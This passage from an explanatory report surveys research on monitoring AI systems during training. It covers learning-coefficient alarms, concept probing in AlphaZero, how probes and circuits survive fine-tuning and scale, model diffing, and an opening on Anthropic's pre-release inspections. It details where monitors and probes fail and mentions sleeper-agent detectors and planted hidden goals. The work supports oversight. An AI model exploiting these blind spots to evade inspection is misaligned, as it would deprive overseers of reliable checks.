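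Estimating the coefficient takes a lot of compute. For each estimate, Elliott and colleagues ran five chains of 6,000 steps with 4,800 levels at each step, or 144 million levels for one checkpoint of a simple agent, a mouse on an empty grid. A network's size alone doesn't rule the method out, because *Patterning in Practice* (2026) applied the same kind of sampling to a network with 9 billion weights that scores language models' answers.

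Choosing the settings is harder. With a weak pull, the sampler may find better weights than the ones it started from, in effect training the network, or it may wander off to policies no better than an arbitrary one. With a strong pull, it may stay so close to the start that noise swamps the differences in loss. Researchers usually have no true value to compare the result with. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) points out that this makes it difficult to tell whether the sampling has settled down, and that tuning it can take a lot of resources.

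Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, found that these problems are serious in a real language model. They studied Pythia-1B, an open model with about a billion weights and 154 public checkpoints. Under standard settings, the sampler moved each weight by several times its typical size, which changed the model's predictions enough that the estimate partly described a different model. A pull toward the original weights strong enough to prevent this dominated the estimate, which then reflected almost nothing about the loss. They therefore restricted their measurements to changes that preserved the model's predictions.

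The researchers wanted to know whether the shape of the loss around a component reveals how much the component matters. Pythia-1B has 144 components, counting its attention heads and the larger processing blocks between them. The researchers removed and altered these components and found 26 that help the model close nested brackets correctly. They then measured the shape of the loss around all 144 at every checkpoint.

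In the finished model, removing components with a higher LLC also tended to change the predictions more, with a rank correlation of 0.64. The correlation was only 0.16 on brackets in natural text.

The results across training are more relevant to an alarm, and they are mixed. When the loss around a component became steeper, the component usually became more important too, with a median correlation of 0.51 between the changes. But changes in a component's steepness correlated almost as strongly, at 0.50, with changes in the typical importance of all the components. Steepness mostly followed a trend across the whole model, so it could show that something was changing but not where.

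A second measure, closer to the LLC, counts the directions in which a component's weights can't move freely. It was more specific to each component, and its changes correlated with changes in importance at 0.47 for the 118 components outside the bracket circuit, but at only 0.09 for the 26 inside it. Ji and colleagues explain that the components inside became more important by acting more strongly along directions that were already constrained, which leaves the count unchanged. An alarm based on this count would therefore have been least sensitive to changes in the components that performed the task. The study covers one model and one artificial task, so other circuits may behave differently.

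### Warnings found in hindsight

The evidence for the LLC comes largely from hindsight, a weakness that Barez and colleagues also found in other internal warnings. Nobody has shown that the LLC can predict a transition before it occurs. Hoogland and colleagues, for example, smoothed the LLC curve before they looked for the plateaus that separate one stage from the next. A developer in the middle of training would have only the curve up to that point and couldn't be sure that a plateau marked the end of a stage.

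Elliott and colleagues found a formula that gives the time of the mouse's first transition to within about 9 per cent. It uses only the share of episodes with randomly placed cheese and the rate at which the reward shrinks over time, not the LLC. They fitted the formula to the same runs it describes.

Other internal signals have given some lead time in small networks. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) reports that the curvature of the loss rises 600 to 1,600 steps before a network groks modular arithmetic. In *Feature Lottery?* (2026), a statistic of an image network's internal states began to differ from that of a healthy run about eight epochs before a measure of the network's accuracy did. The accuracy then got worse in one case and improved in another, so this signal, like the LLC, doesn't indicate whether a change will be good or bad. The lead times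 also depend on thresholds that the researchers chose afterwards, and they ran each condition only once.

*Prospective Prediction of OOD Degradation from Source-Side Training Dynamics* (2026) comes closer to a real forecast. Its small networks learned to recognise handwritten digits by a shortcut that always matched the label in training. The researchers could use measurements on the training data to predict a later drop in performance on unfamiliar kinds of data before the drop became visible. The length of training alone was not enough to predict it. The researchers leave open how much warning an alarm should give and how many false warnings would be acceptable.

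### What a fair test would need

In a fair test of an LLC alarm, researchers would fix every choice before the new runs begin, including the sampler's settings, the checkpoints and the threshold. In the gridworld, a threshold of 200 would separate the second phase from the third fairly well. If the estimates in each phase follow a bell curve, about 6 per cent of second-phase estimates would be above 200, and about 7 per cent of third-phase estimates would be below it. But researchers could choose that threshold only after seeing the results, and they have no reason to expect it to work for another network.

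The new runs should include some in which the agent's goal changes, some in which it only becomes more skilled, and some like the corner-only run, in which it learns the wrong goal from the start. At each checkpoint, the researchers should decide whether to raise the alarm using only the data available by then. They should also compare the LLC alarm with one based on the reward, which takes almost no computation. In the mouse's main runs, the regret fell as the LLC rose, so the LLC might have given no warning beyond what the reward gave.

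Developers need to measure the false alarm rate per training run as well as per checkpoint. If each checkpoint had a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm and the errors were independent, a harmless run with 154 checkpoints, as many as Pythia-1B has, would have a 79 per cent chance of at least one false alarm. Developers who saw false alarms in most runs would soon stop paying attention to them.

Each alarm should lead to an inspection that the researchers have also planned in advance, because the LLC can't show whether a change is harmful. For the mouse, they would move the cheese and watch where the mouse goes. For a language model, they could compare what the model favours before and after the change, using behavioural tests or a trait monitor like those developed for fine-tuning. They should also inspect some checkpoints that raised no alarm, because otherwise they would have no reason to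 look at the corner-only mouse.

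## AlphaZero: tracking human concepts as a system passes human skill

An alarm such as the local learning coefficient can show that a network has changed, but not what it has learned. Chess lets researchers test for specific concepts, because people have spent centuries naming them and programmers have written exact definitions of many. DeepMind's AlphaZero started from random play and became stronger than any human without seeing a human game. If a system's concepts become unreadable as it overtakes people, researchers should be able to observe the change in AlphaZero.

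AlphaZero has two parts. A neural network takes a position and produces a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. A search procedure then uses the network to explore possible continuations and choose a move. The system plays against itself, and training adjusts the network to predict the search's choices and the results of the games.

### Probing a million steps of training

In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) probed the network for human chess concepts at checkpoints across a million training steps. They defined each concept as a formula that gives a number for any position. Many came from Stockfish 8, a chess program with hand-written rules for scoring material (what each side's pieces are worth), king safety, threats, mobility (how freely the pieces can move) and other features. The researchers wrote 116 more,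 such as whether a player still has both bishops.

They took positions from 100,000 human games and fitted a new linear probe for every concept, at each of the network's 20 blocks of layers and at each checkpoint. They then scored each probe on positions it had not seen. For concepts with a range of values, the score was

*r*² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared distances from the mean).

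Suppose three positions have mobility scores of 1, 2 and 3, and a probe predicts 1.5, 2 and 2.5. The squared errors add up to 0.5, and the squared distances of the scores from their mean add up to 2, so *r*² is 1 − 0.5/2 = 0.75. A perfect probe would score 1, and one that always guessed the mean would score 0.

Each concept has a grid of probe scores, with one score for each block at each training step. The grid includes two controls, probes on the raw board and probes on the untrained network. For many concepts, both controls scored low, so the later rise in scores came from what the network had learned.

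Scores for many concepts stayed low until about training step 32,000, then rose quickly. In the trained network, they climbed over roughly the first ten blocks and then levelled off. In a longer preprint of the paper, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) reported that from step 64,000 onwards, even Stockfish's overall score for a position, which combines all its rules, reached an *r*² above 0.75 after ten blocks.

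### Material first, king safety later

A probe can find a concept that the network doesn't use, so the researchers also fitted a weighted sum of human concepts to AlphaZero's estimate of who would win. Material and space had detectable weights by training step 2,000. The weights for king safety, threats and mobility became detectable only after step 8,000 and didn't grow much until step 32,000. By step 128,000, the weights for individual pieces were close to the values in chess books.

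Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one of the paper's authors, compared games between checkpoints before seeing these results, and his account fits the weights well. He thought the version from step 16,000 had only a crude grasp of material, while the version from step 32,000, which beat it in all 100 games, had a solid one. Over the next two doublings of training, he thought king safety improved most.

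AlphaZero's goal did not change during training. It was always trained to win games, and the researchers knew that. Someone who read the weights as a list of what AlphaZero cared about might have mistaken the shift from material towards king safety for value drift, when the network had only learned more about how to win. The case therefore tests whether people can read a system's concepts as it improves, but not whether they would notice a change in its goals.

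Readable concepts also do not determine what a network will favour. When the researchers repeated the training, the concepts developed in much the same way, but the networks' opening play developed differently. In one well-known position, two of four networks gave about 90 per cent probability to one reply, while the other two gave 86 to 89 per cent to another. Many experts consider the two replies equally good.

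### Why some concepts became harder to read

A few concepts became harder to decode later in training or in later blocks. Stockfish's score for threats became easier to decode as AlphaZero improved, and then harder. After about 100,000 training steps, Stockfish's score for material became harder to decode from the later blocks. Its score for imbalance, a correction for the mix of pieces each side has, could be decoded from early blocks but not from the last one.

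McGrath and colleagues offer two explanations. The network may use the information in an early block and then discard it. That would fit imbalance, which had almost no weight in AlphaZero's estimate of who would win. Or the network may keep the information in a form that a linear probe can't detect. For example, suppose the network represents a threat by activating exactly one of two units, rather than both or neither. No weighted sum of the two units can separate "threat" from "no threat", but a slightly more complex probe could do so easily.

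A more complex probe may not show which explanation is right, because a flexible enough probe could compute the threats from the positions of the pieces, which the network carries forward through its blocks. The probe would then succeed whether or not the network still represented threats. The researchers kept their probes simple for this reason. They also made each probe rely on few activations, so the probes may have missed concepts that the network spreads across many.

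There is a third possibility, which I find at least as plausible for threats and material: AlphaZero may have come to disagree with Stockfish.

 

Both scores mix facts about the board with a judgement of what those facts are worth. The plainer facts stayed readable. Probes accurately detected whether a player could capture the opponent's queen, and a simple difference in piece counts became easier to decode in later blocks. If AlphaZero values the same pieces and threats differently from Stockfish, refitting the probe won't help, because the labels come from Stockfish, the weaker player.

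The largest errors support this. In the 12 most extreme cases where a probe for Stockfish's overall score rated White's position higher than Stockfish did, White could take Black's queen. Stockfish handles such exchanges through search, whereas AlphaZero's network seems to look a move ahead. Although the probe was trained on Stockfish's scores, it had partly picked up AlphaZero's own evaluation.

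Most of the human concepts that became readable were still readable in the final network, which is evidence against the idea that greater skill by itself makes a system's concepts foreign. *Information based explanation methods for deep learning agents* (2023) reports comparable results for an open-source network with AlphaZero's architecture. But chess is a favourable case, because the pieces and the board stayed the same however strong AlphaZero became, so it never faced an ontological crisis. The researchers also refitted their probes at every checkpoint, so they didn't test whether an old probe would keep working on later checkpoints.

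Reading the network may also miss concepts that the search has already discovered. Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022) studied AlphaZero on the board game Hex in *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*. They found that the search discovered concepts before the network learned to encode them, so a monitor that read only activations would have detected those concepts late.

The larger gap is concepts that nobody thought to look for. McGrath and colleagues broke the activations into components without using labels, and they could not explain most of the components in the later layers.

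### Looking for concepts outside human play

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for such concepts. They started with positions where two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. The versions were 75 Elo points apart, so the stronger would be expected to score about 61 per cent against the weaker. AlphaZero had learned whatever separated them late in its training.

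For each position, the researchers compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred with lines it had rejected. They then looked for a direction that used as few activations as possible and along which the preferred line was higher at every step. Suppose a layer has two activations. In the preferred line they are (2, 1) and then (3, 1), and in a rejected line they are (1, 1) and then (1, 2). The first activation is higher in the preferred line at both steps, so the direction (1, 0), which uses only that activation, is enough.

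This produces many directions, including familiar concepts and quirks of a single position. Schut and colleagues filtered them in two ways:

- **Can another network learn it?** They took an early checkpoint that agreed with the final AlphaZero on fewer than 20 per cent of a concept's example positions, trained it on some of those examples and tested it on the rest. A useful concept should teach the student more than random positions from AlphaZero's games would. This stage removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates.
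- **Is it new to people?** They tried to rebuild each direction from the patterns of activations that human games produce, and then from those that AlphaZero's games produce. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games always gave the better match, which removed another 27.1 per cent.

Of 1,000 candidates, about 17 would survive both filters. Many of the other 983 were probably familiar or useless, so failing a filter doesn't mean a concept was beyond human understanding. But the survivors aren't a representative sample, because the first filter favours concepts that are easy to teach. The second filter measures novelty against recorded games, which may leave out things that players understand but rarely get to use.

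### What four grandmasters learned

The researchers then tried to teach these concepts to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each first solved a set of puzzles, then studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for them, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct after studying |
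|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25 to 47 per cent. Performance improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and got worse on 2. Each round had only about four puzzles per concept, so one lucky answer could change a concept's result.

The grandmasters may also have learned something more general, such as to look for strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this but think it is less likely with players at this level, who look for non-obvious ideas anyway. A second group that studied unrelated AlphaZero positions would have helped settle the question, but the researchers made that comparison only for their student networks.

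One puzzle shows the difficulty the players faced. The grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, provoking Black to advance a pawn, and then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. This seemingly pointless detour matters because the pawn's advance weakens Black's king. Several moves later, the weakness lets White give up a queen, conventionally worth 9 points, for a bishop and a knight worth 6. Without it, White would have a losing position.

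The researchers could explain this line move by move, but found it much harder to say what it had in common with the concept's other examples. People may therefore learn to use a concept without being able to name it. That would still be useful to an auditor, because someone who has learned the concept can anticipate what the system will do. But learning this way is slow. Some of the best players in the world spent hours on each concept, and they could check their answers against AlphaZero's. An auditor studying an unfamiliar concept about people or power would have no such answers to check against.

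So the study found concepts from outside human play that people could partly learn, which is evidence against the strongest claim, that people can't understand any of a superhuman system's new concepts. It doesn't show how many of those concepts people could learn. The method can find only concepts that correspond to a single direction, and AlphaZero may have others.

### Readable concepts and the final move

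Later work on chess complicates these findings. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) probed a grandmaster-level transformer for six concepts, such as control of the centre. Accuracy was as high as 85 per cent in early layers but typically fell to between 50 and 65 per cent by layer 15 of 18. They conclude that systems become more alien as they optimise for performance. But they compared layers of one finished network, not weaker and stronger versions of it, so the drop is closer to the late-block decline in AlphaZero than to a loss of readability with growing skill.

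In their other experiment, which bears more directly on monitoring, they tested the probes on Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces' starting squares. One probe's accuracy at recognising a well-placed knight fell from 84 to 72 per cent, although the network hadn't changed. Refitting on Chess960 positions didn't help, perhaps because there were only 240 of them.

Other researchers have gone beyond probes by intervening on Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine trained in AlphaZero's style. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) broke the network's computation into sparse components, found recognisable tactical considerations, and checked these findings by changing the network's internal states.

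*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) found that even a correct reading of a network's internals may not predict its move. The researchers applied Leela's final move-choosing step to the activations of earlier layers to see what the network would have played at each stage. In 8,648 puzzles, an intermediate layer would have played the winning move, but the network finally chose a different one. The winning moves were often sacrifices, and the network usually replaced them with quiet moves. Steering it away from cautious play recovered 71.7 per cent of the lost solutions.

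Leela had not adopted a different goal in these positions. In 97 per cent of them, it estimated a higher chance of winning after the correct move than after the one it chose. Someone who read only the middle layers would have mispredicted Leela's move, and its play alone might have suggested that it had never found the correct one.

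## Whether findings survive further training and larger scale

Researchers studying AlphaZero fitted new probes at every checkpoint, which takes little human effort when a program can label the chess positions. For most properties of a language model, people have to supply the labels, so an auditor would rather keep using an old probe. But that probe may become inaccurate if further training changes which direction in the model's activations represents the property.

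When further training rotates a concept's direction by an angle θ, an old probe's signal shrinks in proportion to cos θ, as it does for decoders of drifting mouse brain activity. If harmful and harmless requests lie 4 units apart, the old probe measures a gap of 4 cos θ, which is 2 units at 60 degrees and zero at 90, even if the model still encodes the concept perfectly. Beyond 90 degrees, the probe scores harmful requests lower than harmless ones.

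How much a smaller gap matters depends on the spread of scores within each group. If scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 units, a harmful request scores higher than a harmless one 92 per cent of the time before any rotation. This falls to 89 per cent after a rotation of 30 degrees, 76 per cent after 60, and 50 per cent, the same as guessing, after 90. So a probe can still work quite well after a moderate rotation.

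### Old probes on new models

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) tested this on four base models, which have had only their initial training on text. Tsatsos trained a probe on each model to separate 200 requests that a model should refuse from 250 that it should answer. Both sets used the same alarming words. For example, one request asked about killing a person and another about killing a Python process (a running program).

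Tsatsos then applied each probe, unchanged, to two models trained from its base model, the developer's chat version and a reasoning model from DeepSeek. DeepSeek made the reasoning model by distillation, which here meant fine-tuning the base model on 800,000 examples prepared with a stronger model.

The direction from harmless to harmful requests rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but the probes worked about as well as before. Their AUROC, which was 0.88 to 0.93 on the base models, changed by between −0.011 and +0.027. On the distilled models, the old probes kept 88 to 98 per cent of the separation that newly fitted probes achieved, more than the 82 to 86 per cent predicted by the cosine rule. This is likely because a probe's weights don't point exactly from one group's average to the other's, so part of the rotation can happen at right angles to the weights, where it doesn't affect the score.

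The alarm threshold held up less well than the ranking. On a second set of requests, which sounded dangerous but were harmless, the probes wrongly flagged 29 to 42 per cent in the base models and 38 to 68 per cent in the distilled ones. The trait monitor for fine-tuning needed recalibration for much the same reason. These false alarms suggest that the probes partly detect alarming language, which may be easier for a model to preserve than a judgement about harm.

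This kind of distillation is meant to make a model much better at reasoning, so these probes kept working through a real change in ability. But when Gilg and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen to be sadistic, their preference probe failed even though the model's abilities had hardly changed. Whether a probe keeps working may therefore depend more on what training changes than on how much the model improves. However, the probes also differed in what they measured, since the earlier ones classified requests and the preference probe predicted what the model would choose.

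Findings seem more likely to carry over between models trained from the same base model. The detector MacDiarmid and colleagues built for sleeper agents worked across agents with different hidden behaviour if they shared a base model, but not across different base models.

### Four traits through a whole training run

Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) studied a much larger gain in capability in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*. They tracked directions for four traits (evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour) through the initial training of OLMo-3-7B, from checkpoints that could barely write coherent text to the finished model, and then into its chat versions.

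An early checkpoint can't follow an instruction to behave badly, so the researchers gave it a description of a character called Alex, who was, for example, malicious or harmless, and had it continue a story. They kept only coherent continuations that expressed the intended trait, then subtracted the average activations for one version of Alex from those for the other.

This worked after only 0.22 per cent of the initial training, although the directions for different traits appeared at different times and humour barely emerged by the end. The earliest directions had a cosine of about 0.3 (an angle of about 73 degrees) with those at the end of initial training, while two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of around 0.02. When the researchers added the early directions to the finished chat model's activations, its answers still expressed the traits more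 strongly, though later directions had more effect.

An early direction that can still steer the finished model might be of little use for monitoring it, because steering can work with a less accurate direction. Adding a long enough vector in a direction 73 degrees off still moves the activations some way towards the right one, but a probe at that angle would keep only about 30 per cent of the separation between groups.

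The traits themselves also changed somewhat. Sadism became more common in the malicious continuations early in training, so "evil" didn't mean quite the same thing at every checkpoint. In a second model, Apertus-8B, most traits behaved similarly, but evil directions taken from checkpoints before 13 trillion tokens of training had almost no effect on the chat version.

### The same algorithm in different components

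Researchers can also check whether a network's circuits persist. A circuit is the smallest part of the network that can still perform a task when researchers corrupt the activity everywhere else. The main early study of this, *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024), followed the Pythia family of open models through 300 billion tokens of training.

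One task was to complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In the circuit that does this, some attention heads detect that John has appeared twice, others use that information to turn attention away from John, and a last group copies the remaining name.

The attention heads that did each job changed during training. In a model with 160 million weights, one head started copying names after 4 billion tokens of training and abruptly stopped at 30 billion, but the model could still do the task using other heads. The algorithm's three steps stayed the same once the circuit had formed, and Tigges and colleagues found largely the same steps in models with up to 2.8 billion weights. A description of the algorithm would still have been correct after an auditor's note that a particular head copies names had gone out of date.

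However, the Pythia models did not get much better at these tasks while the algorithm stayed the same. The tasks were simple enough that all but the smallest model reached about the same performance. In modular addition, the algorithm changed when the network went from memorising answers to calculating them. The Pythia result therefore doesn't show that an algorithm will last once a model finds a better one.

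A component's layer also changes with model size. In *Architecture, Not Scale*, Venkatesh (2026) compared three Pythia models with three from the Qwen2.5 family, in which groups of attention heads share part of their computation. In Pythia, the head that mattered most for the name task was in layer 8 of the smallest model, layer 12 of the middle one and layer 16 of the largest. In Qwen, it was in layer 23 of the smallest model but in the first layer of the other two. Removing one head ruined Qwen's performance, while ruining Pythia's took two to five removals.

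Venkatesh concludes that architecture predicts a circuit's concentration better than size does. But the model families also had different training data. And damaging the first layer may disrupt everything after it, so the effect of that damage doesn't prove that the task's main computation happens there.

### How alike are separately trained models?

An interpretation is more likely to last if separately trained models end up with similar internals. The easiest comparison is between runs that differ only in random seed, which determines the starting weights and the data order. *PolyPythias* (2025) provides ten such runs for each of five model sizes and reports that training was largely stable, with some exceptions.

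*Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) studies attention heads that attend to the previous token, using nine seeds at each of four model sizes. These heads appeared after about 2 billion tokens in nearly every run, but their position in the network varied much more than their timing. Larger models developed them earlier, and two models of different sizes developed them on more similar schedules when both were large.

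That fits the Platonic Representation Hypothesis of Huh and colleagues (2024). As Trott describes it, the hypothesis predicts that larger models with more training data will represent things more similarly. Several earlier findings also point towards convergence. For example, Vetter and colleagues found similar persona features in four language models, and human chess concepts developed in much the same way when DeepMind repeated AlphaZero's training.

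Even with this kind of convergence, a probe trained on one model might not work on another. Both models might represent a bribe as more similar to a theft than to a gift, but use completely different directions to do so.

### Old features in new contexts

Further training can change when a direction becomes active without changing its meaning. Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, trained sparse autoencoders on six base models and applied them to the chat versions. The autoencoders explained only 7 to 8 percentage points less of the variation in activations on the chat versions than on the base models.

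The researchers then looked at tokens for which the base and chat models had clearly different activations. Both models used the same set of features, but partly different ones were active on the same text. Each model had 100 active features per token, of which roughly 18 to 67 were active in both models (10 to 50 per cent of the features active in either).

Refusal is the main example. In the chat version of Gemma-2-2B, Galichin and colleagues picked the 64 features whose activity rose most on harmful requests. When they did the same in the base model, only 5 of the 64 features were the same. A direction built from the chat model's features made the chat model refuse harmless requests about half the time, while one built from the base model's features did so less than 5 per cent of the time. An auditor would have missed this change by looking only for new features, or by assuming that the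 old features still responded to the same requests.

*Feature Drift* argues that fine-tuning mostly repurposes old concepts rather than creating new ones. Its evidence for repurposing is good but doesn't rule out new concepts. The direction built from the chat model's features had a cosine of 0.51 with the actual refusal direction, so it accounted for only about a quarter of it. The rest might include something that an autoencoder trained on the base model can't represent. The comparison also used different prompt formats for the two models, which could explain some of the difference. Other researchers have found features that seem specific to chat models, including some for using tools and apologising.

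### Nearly perpendicular, without further training

Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) found a real counterpart to the worst case in the calculation, a rotation of 90 degrees. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, they studied how Llama-3.1-70B represents its own uncertainty about the next token. They grouped the model's activations by how uncertain it was and averaged each group. In both the base model and the chat model, the averages formed a curve ordered from low to high uncertainty, but the average cosine between matching points on the two curves was close to zero in all 80 layers.

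The base model was reading web pages, while the chat model was reading its own replies in a chat format. The model, the kind of text, the format and the author all changed at once, so the comparison is not enough to conclude that fine-tuning completely rearranged the representation.

Asvin G. and Lindsey ran a control that kept the chat model and format fixed and changed only which model wrote the assistant's replies. The representations for the chat model's own replies and for another model's were still nearly perpendicular. Most of the difference therefore seems to depend on whether the model is reading its own writing.

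This is a problem for monitoring because a probe could fail even without further training. Researchers often fit probes to text that people or other models wrote, then use them while a model generates its own text. A probe that passed every test on the prepared text might then detect almost nothing. However, uncertainty may be a special case. Steering along these directions also barely changed the model's actual uncertainty, so the model may not rely on them.

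### How much would a second run differ?

A real difference between two checkpoints may not come from the training method, because repeating the same training also gives a slightly different result. Chen, Le and colleagues (2026) measured this variation in Qwen3-1.7B in *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*. They recorded which sparse-autoencoder features were active together and kept the 10,000 strongest pairs.

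A short round of supervised fine-tuning replaced about 300 of the 10,000 pairs. Two rounds with different random seeds differed from each other by about 180 pairs, so the effect of fine-tuning was clearly larger than the noise. This result held in a second model. The change from direct preference optimisation was close to its noise level. The change from a light round of reinforcement learning was no larger than the noise, even though the training had made the model better at its task. The measurements used general text, so they could have missed changes that appear only during the task.

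A few reruns can't provide strong statistical evidence, however large the effect looks. If fine-tuning changed the model no more than a rerun does, the original model would be like one more rerun. With four reruns, the original could then be the odd one out of five models by chance one time in five. Reaching the usual 5 per cent significance threshold by this reasoning alone takes 19 reruns. Chen and colleagues later did 20, and the original was the odd one out every time.

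The measurement tools also introduce variation. Rebuilding the same list of pairs on a different type of graphics processor changed it by about as much as a rerun did. Sparse autoencoders trained on identical data share only about 30 per cent of their features, according to earlier work that Chen and colleagues cite, so a feature missing from a new autoencoder may still be present in the model. A different pattern of active features also does not necessarily mean that the model computes differently. When the researchers intervened on the changed features, they found no consistent sign of a new mechanism.

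### Updating an old interpretation

Model diffing compares two versions of a model to find out what training changed. The simplest approach, which Galichin and colleagues used, is to apply an autoencoder trained on the old version to both. However, that autoencoder can describe the new version only in terms of features it learned from the old one.

A crosscoder avoids this problem by learning one dictionary for both versions of the model. Researchers run the same text through both versions, and the crosscoder summarises each pair of activations as a single list of feature strengths. It is trained to reconstruct both versions' activations from that list, using a separate direction for each feature in each version.

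Suppose the feature for French text lies along (1, 0) in the old model and has turned by 60 degrees, to (0.5, 0.87), in the new one. The crosscoder can learn both directions and treat them as one feature, so its existing label can be carried over. If a feature's direction in the old model has a length of almost zero, the feature is probably new. But because training pushes the crosscoder to use few features, a shared feature can look as if it belongs to only one model. Researchers have developed corrections for this error.

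The crosscoder doesn't need labels to match features, because it compares the models on the same text. It can follow a concept whose representation has only moved, but someone still has to interpret any concept that is new or has split. The text also has to bring out the differences between the models, because the crosscoder can't learn a goal that the text never activates. Some text may be too hard for the old model but easy for the new one, and the old model's activations on that text are little help in matching concepts.

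Refitting a probe requires independent labels, such as those on Tsatsos's 450 requests. Running a labeled set like this through each new version of the model would also show whether the old probe still works, which the angle of rotation predicted poorly.

Diffing can be very sensitive when fine-tuning is narrow. Chen and colleagues describe work by Minder and colleagues (2026), who could identify the subject of a model's fine-tuning from differences in its activations on the first few tokens of random text. Mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data largely removed this trace. The clear signals in laboratory experiments may therefore be fainter after the broad training developers normally do.

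### Predicting behaviour on unfamiliar inputs

Internal readings would be more valuable if they could predict what a model will do in situations nobody has tested. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tried to predict when Llama-3-8B-Instruct would answer correctly. In one task, the model had to say whether a price fell within a given range, which requires checking the price against both ends.

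Researchers already knew where the model stores the results of these checks. The team transplanted the stored result from a new question into questions the model had answered correctly. If the model's answers changed as the transplanted result implied, the team predicted that the model had also answered the new question correctly. They compared these predictions with those based on the model's confidence in its answer, which requires only its outputs, and with those from ordinary probes trained to predict correctness.

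On familiar price questions, an ordinary probe did best, with an AUROC of 0.955 compared with 0.907 for the transplant method. When the researchers changed the currency format, the probe dropped to 0.627 and confidence scored at most 0.631, but the transplant method still reached 0.856. The model's own accuracy fell only from 96 to 91 per cent.

The transplant method did best on eight of ten such changes to the inputs, and its average score was about 14 per cent higher than that of earlier methods. Confidence did better in one instruction-following task with longer prompts, at 0.931 compared with 0.860. The transplant method's advantage was also weaker on general-knowledge questions, where researchers know much less about the mechanism. Huang and colleagues predicted whether the model would answer correctly, which concerns its ability rather than its aims.

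Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, studied a problem closer to that of the maze agent. They trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of parentheses. Two rules always gave the same answer on the training data. One accepts any string with equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, while the other also requires them to be properly nested. The rules disagree on the string ")(", which has one of each but isn't properly nested.

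A model's attention patterns on familiar strings often showed which rule it had learned, even when its nearly perfect scores on those strings could not. Some models had heads that treated positions differently once closing parentheses outnumbered opening ones, and these models usually followed the nesting rule on unfamiliar strings.

Surprisingly, when the researchers ablated these heads, they found that some worked against the nesting rule. Their presence was a sign of the rule but did not cause it. Huang and colleagues found that features the model uses were the most reliable, but they compared inputs to one model. Li and colleagues compared many models, and they could learn what the heads indicated only because they had already tested those models on unfamiliar strings. An auditor with a single new system has no comparable set of already tested models.

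In the same experiment, some one-layer models judged unfamiliar strings by their first symbol alone, a rule too crude to explain their success on familiar strings. Other one-layer models had gone through a similar phase earlier in training. Li and colleagues suspect that an earlier circuit survived and that the models had learned to suppress it only on familiar inputs. If so, a value that seems to have disappeared during training might return when the situation changes.

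*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) still describes detecting failures of this sort from a model's internals as a significant challenge.

### What lasted, and through how large a gain

Findings about concepts and algorithms lasted better than findings about particular components, but the studies cover very different gains in ability.

| Level | What lasted | What changed | Gain in ability |
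|---|---|---|---|
| Components | The time at which some attention heads form | Which heads do a job, and in which layer | Little on the tasks studied |
| Directions | Rankings by harm probes; steering with early trait directions | Alarm thresholds; the angle of trait directions, by up to about 73 degrees | From base to reasoning model for the probes; from barely coherent text to a chat assistant for the traits |
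| Algorithms | The steps for completing a sentence with the right name | The method for modular addition | Little for names; from memorising to calculating for addition |
| Concepts | Most features of base models; many human chess concepts | When features are active | From base to chat model; from random to superhuman play in chess |

The evidence from large gains is limited. The chess case is evidence that concepts survive, but not that old readings of them stay valid. Trait directions from the earliest usable checkpoints did carry over, but only for steering. The best test of unchanged probes involved a base model that was trained into a reasoning model of the same size and architecture, so it did not test whether probes survive an increase in scale.

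None of these studies followed a representation of a goal through a large gain in capability. The work on OLMo comes closest, but it tracked evil and sycophancy, which are tendencies that can appear in pursuit of many different goals. A first test could use the sub-tasks that Sen Sharma and colleagues read from a coding model before it wrote any code. The prompt states those sub-tasks, so researchers would know the right answer at every checkpoint and could see when a reading method developed on an earlier checkpoint stopped giving it.

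## Inspecting Claude models before release

A developer has to decide whether to release a finished model using the tools that work on it now. It can't wait for someone to track a goal as a model becomes much more capable. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has described how it uses readings of a model's internals in that decision. Its researchers first tried the idea on a model they had given a hidden goal.

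### A model with a planted objective

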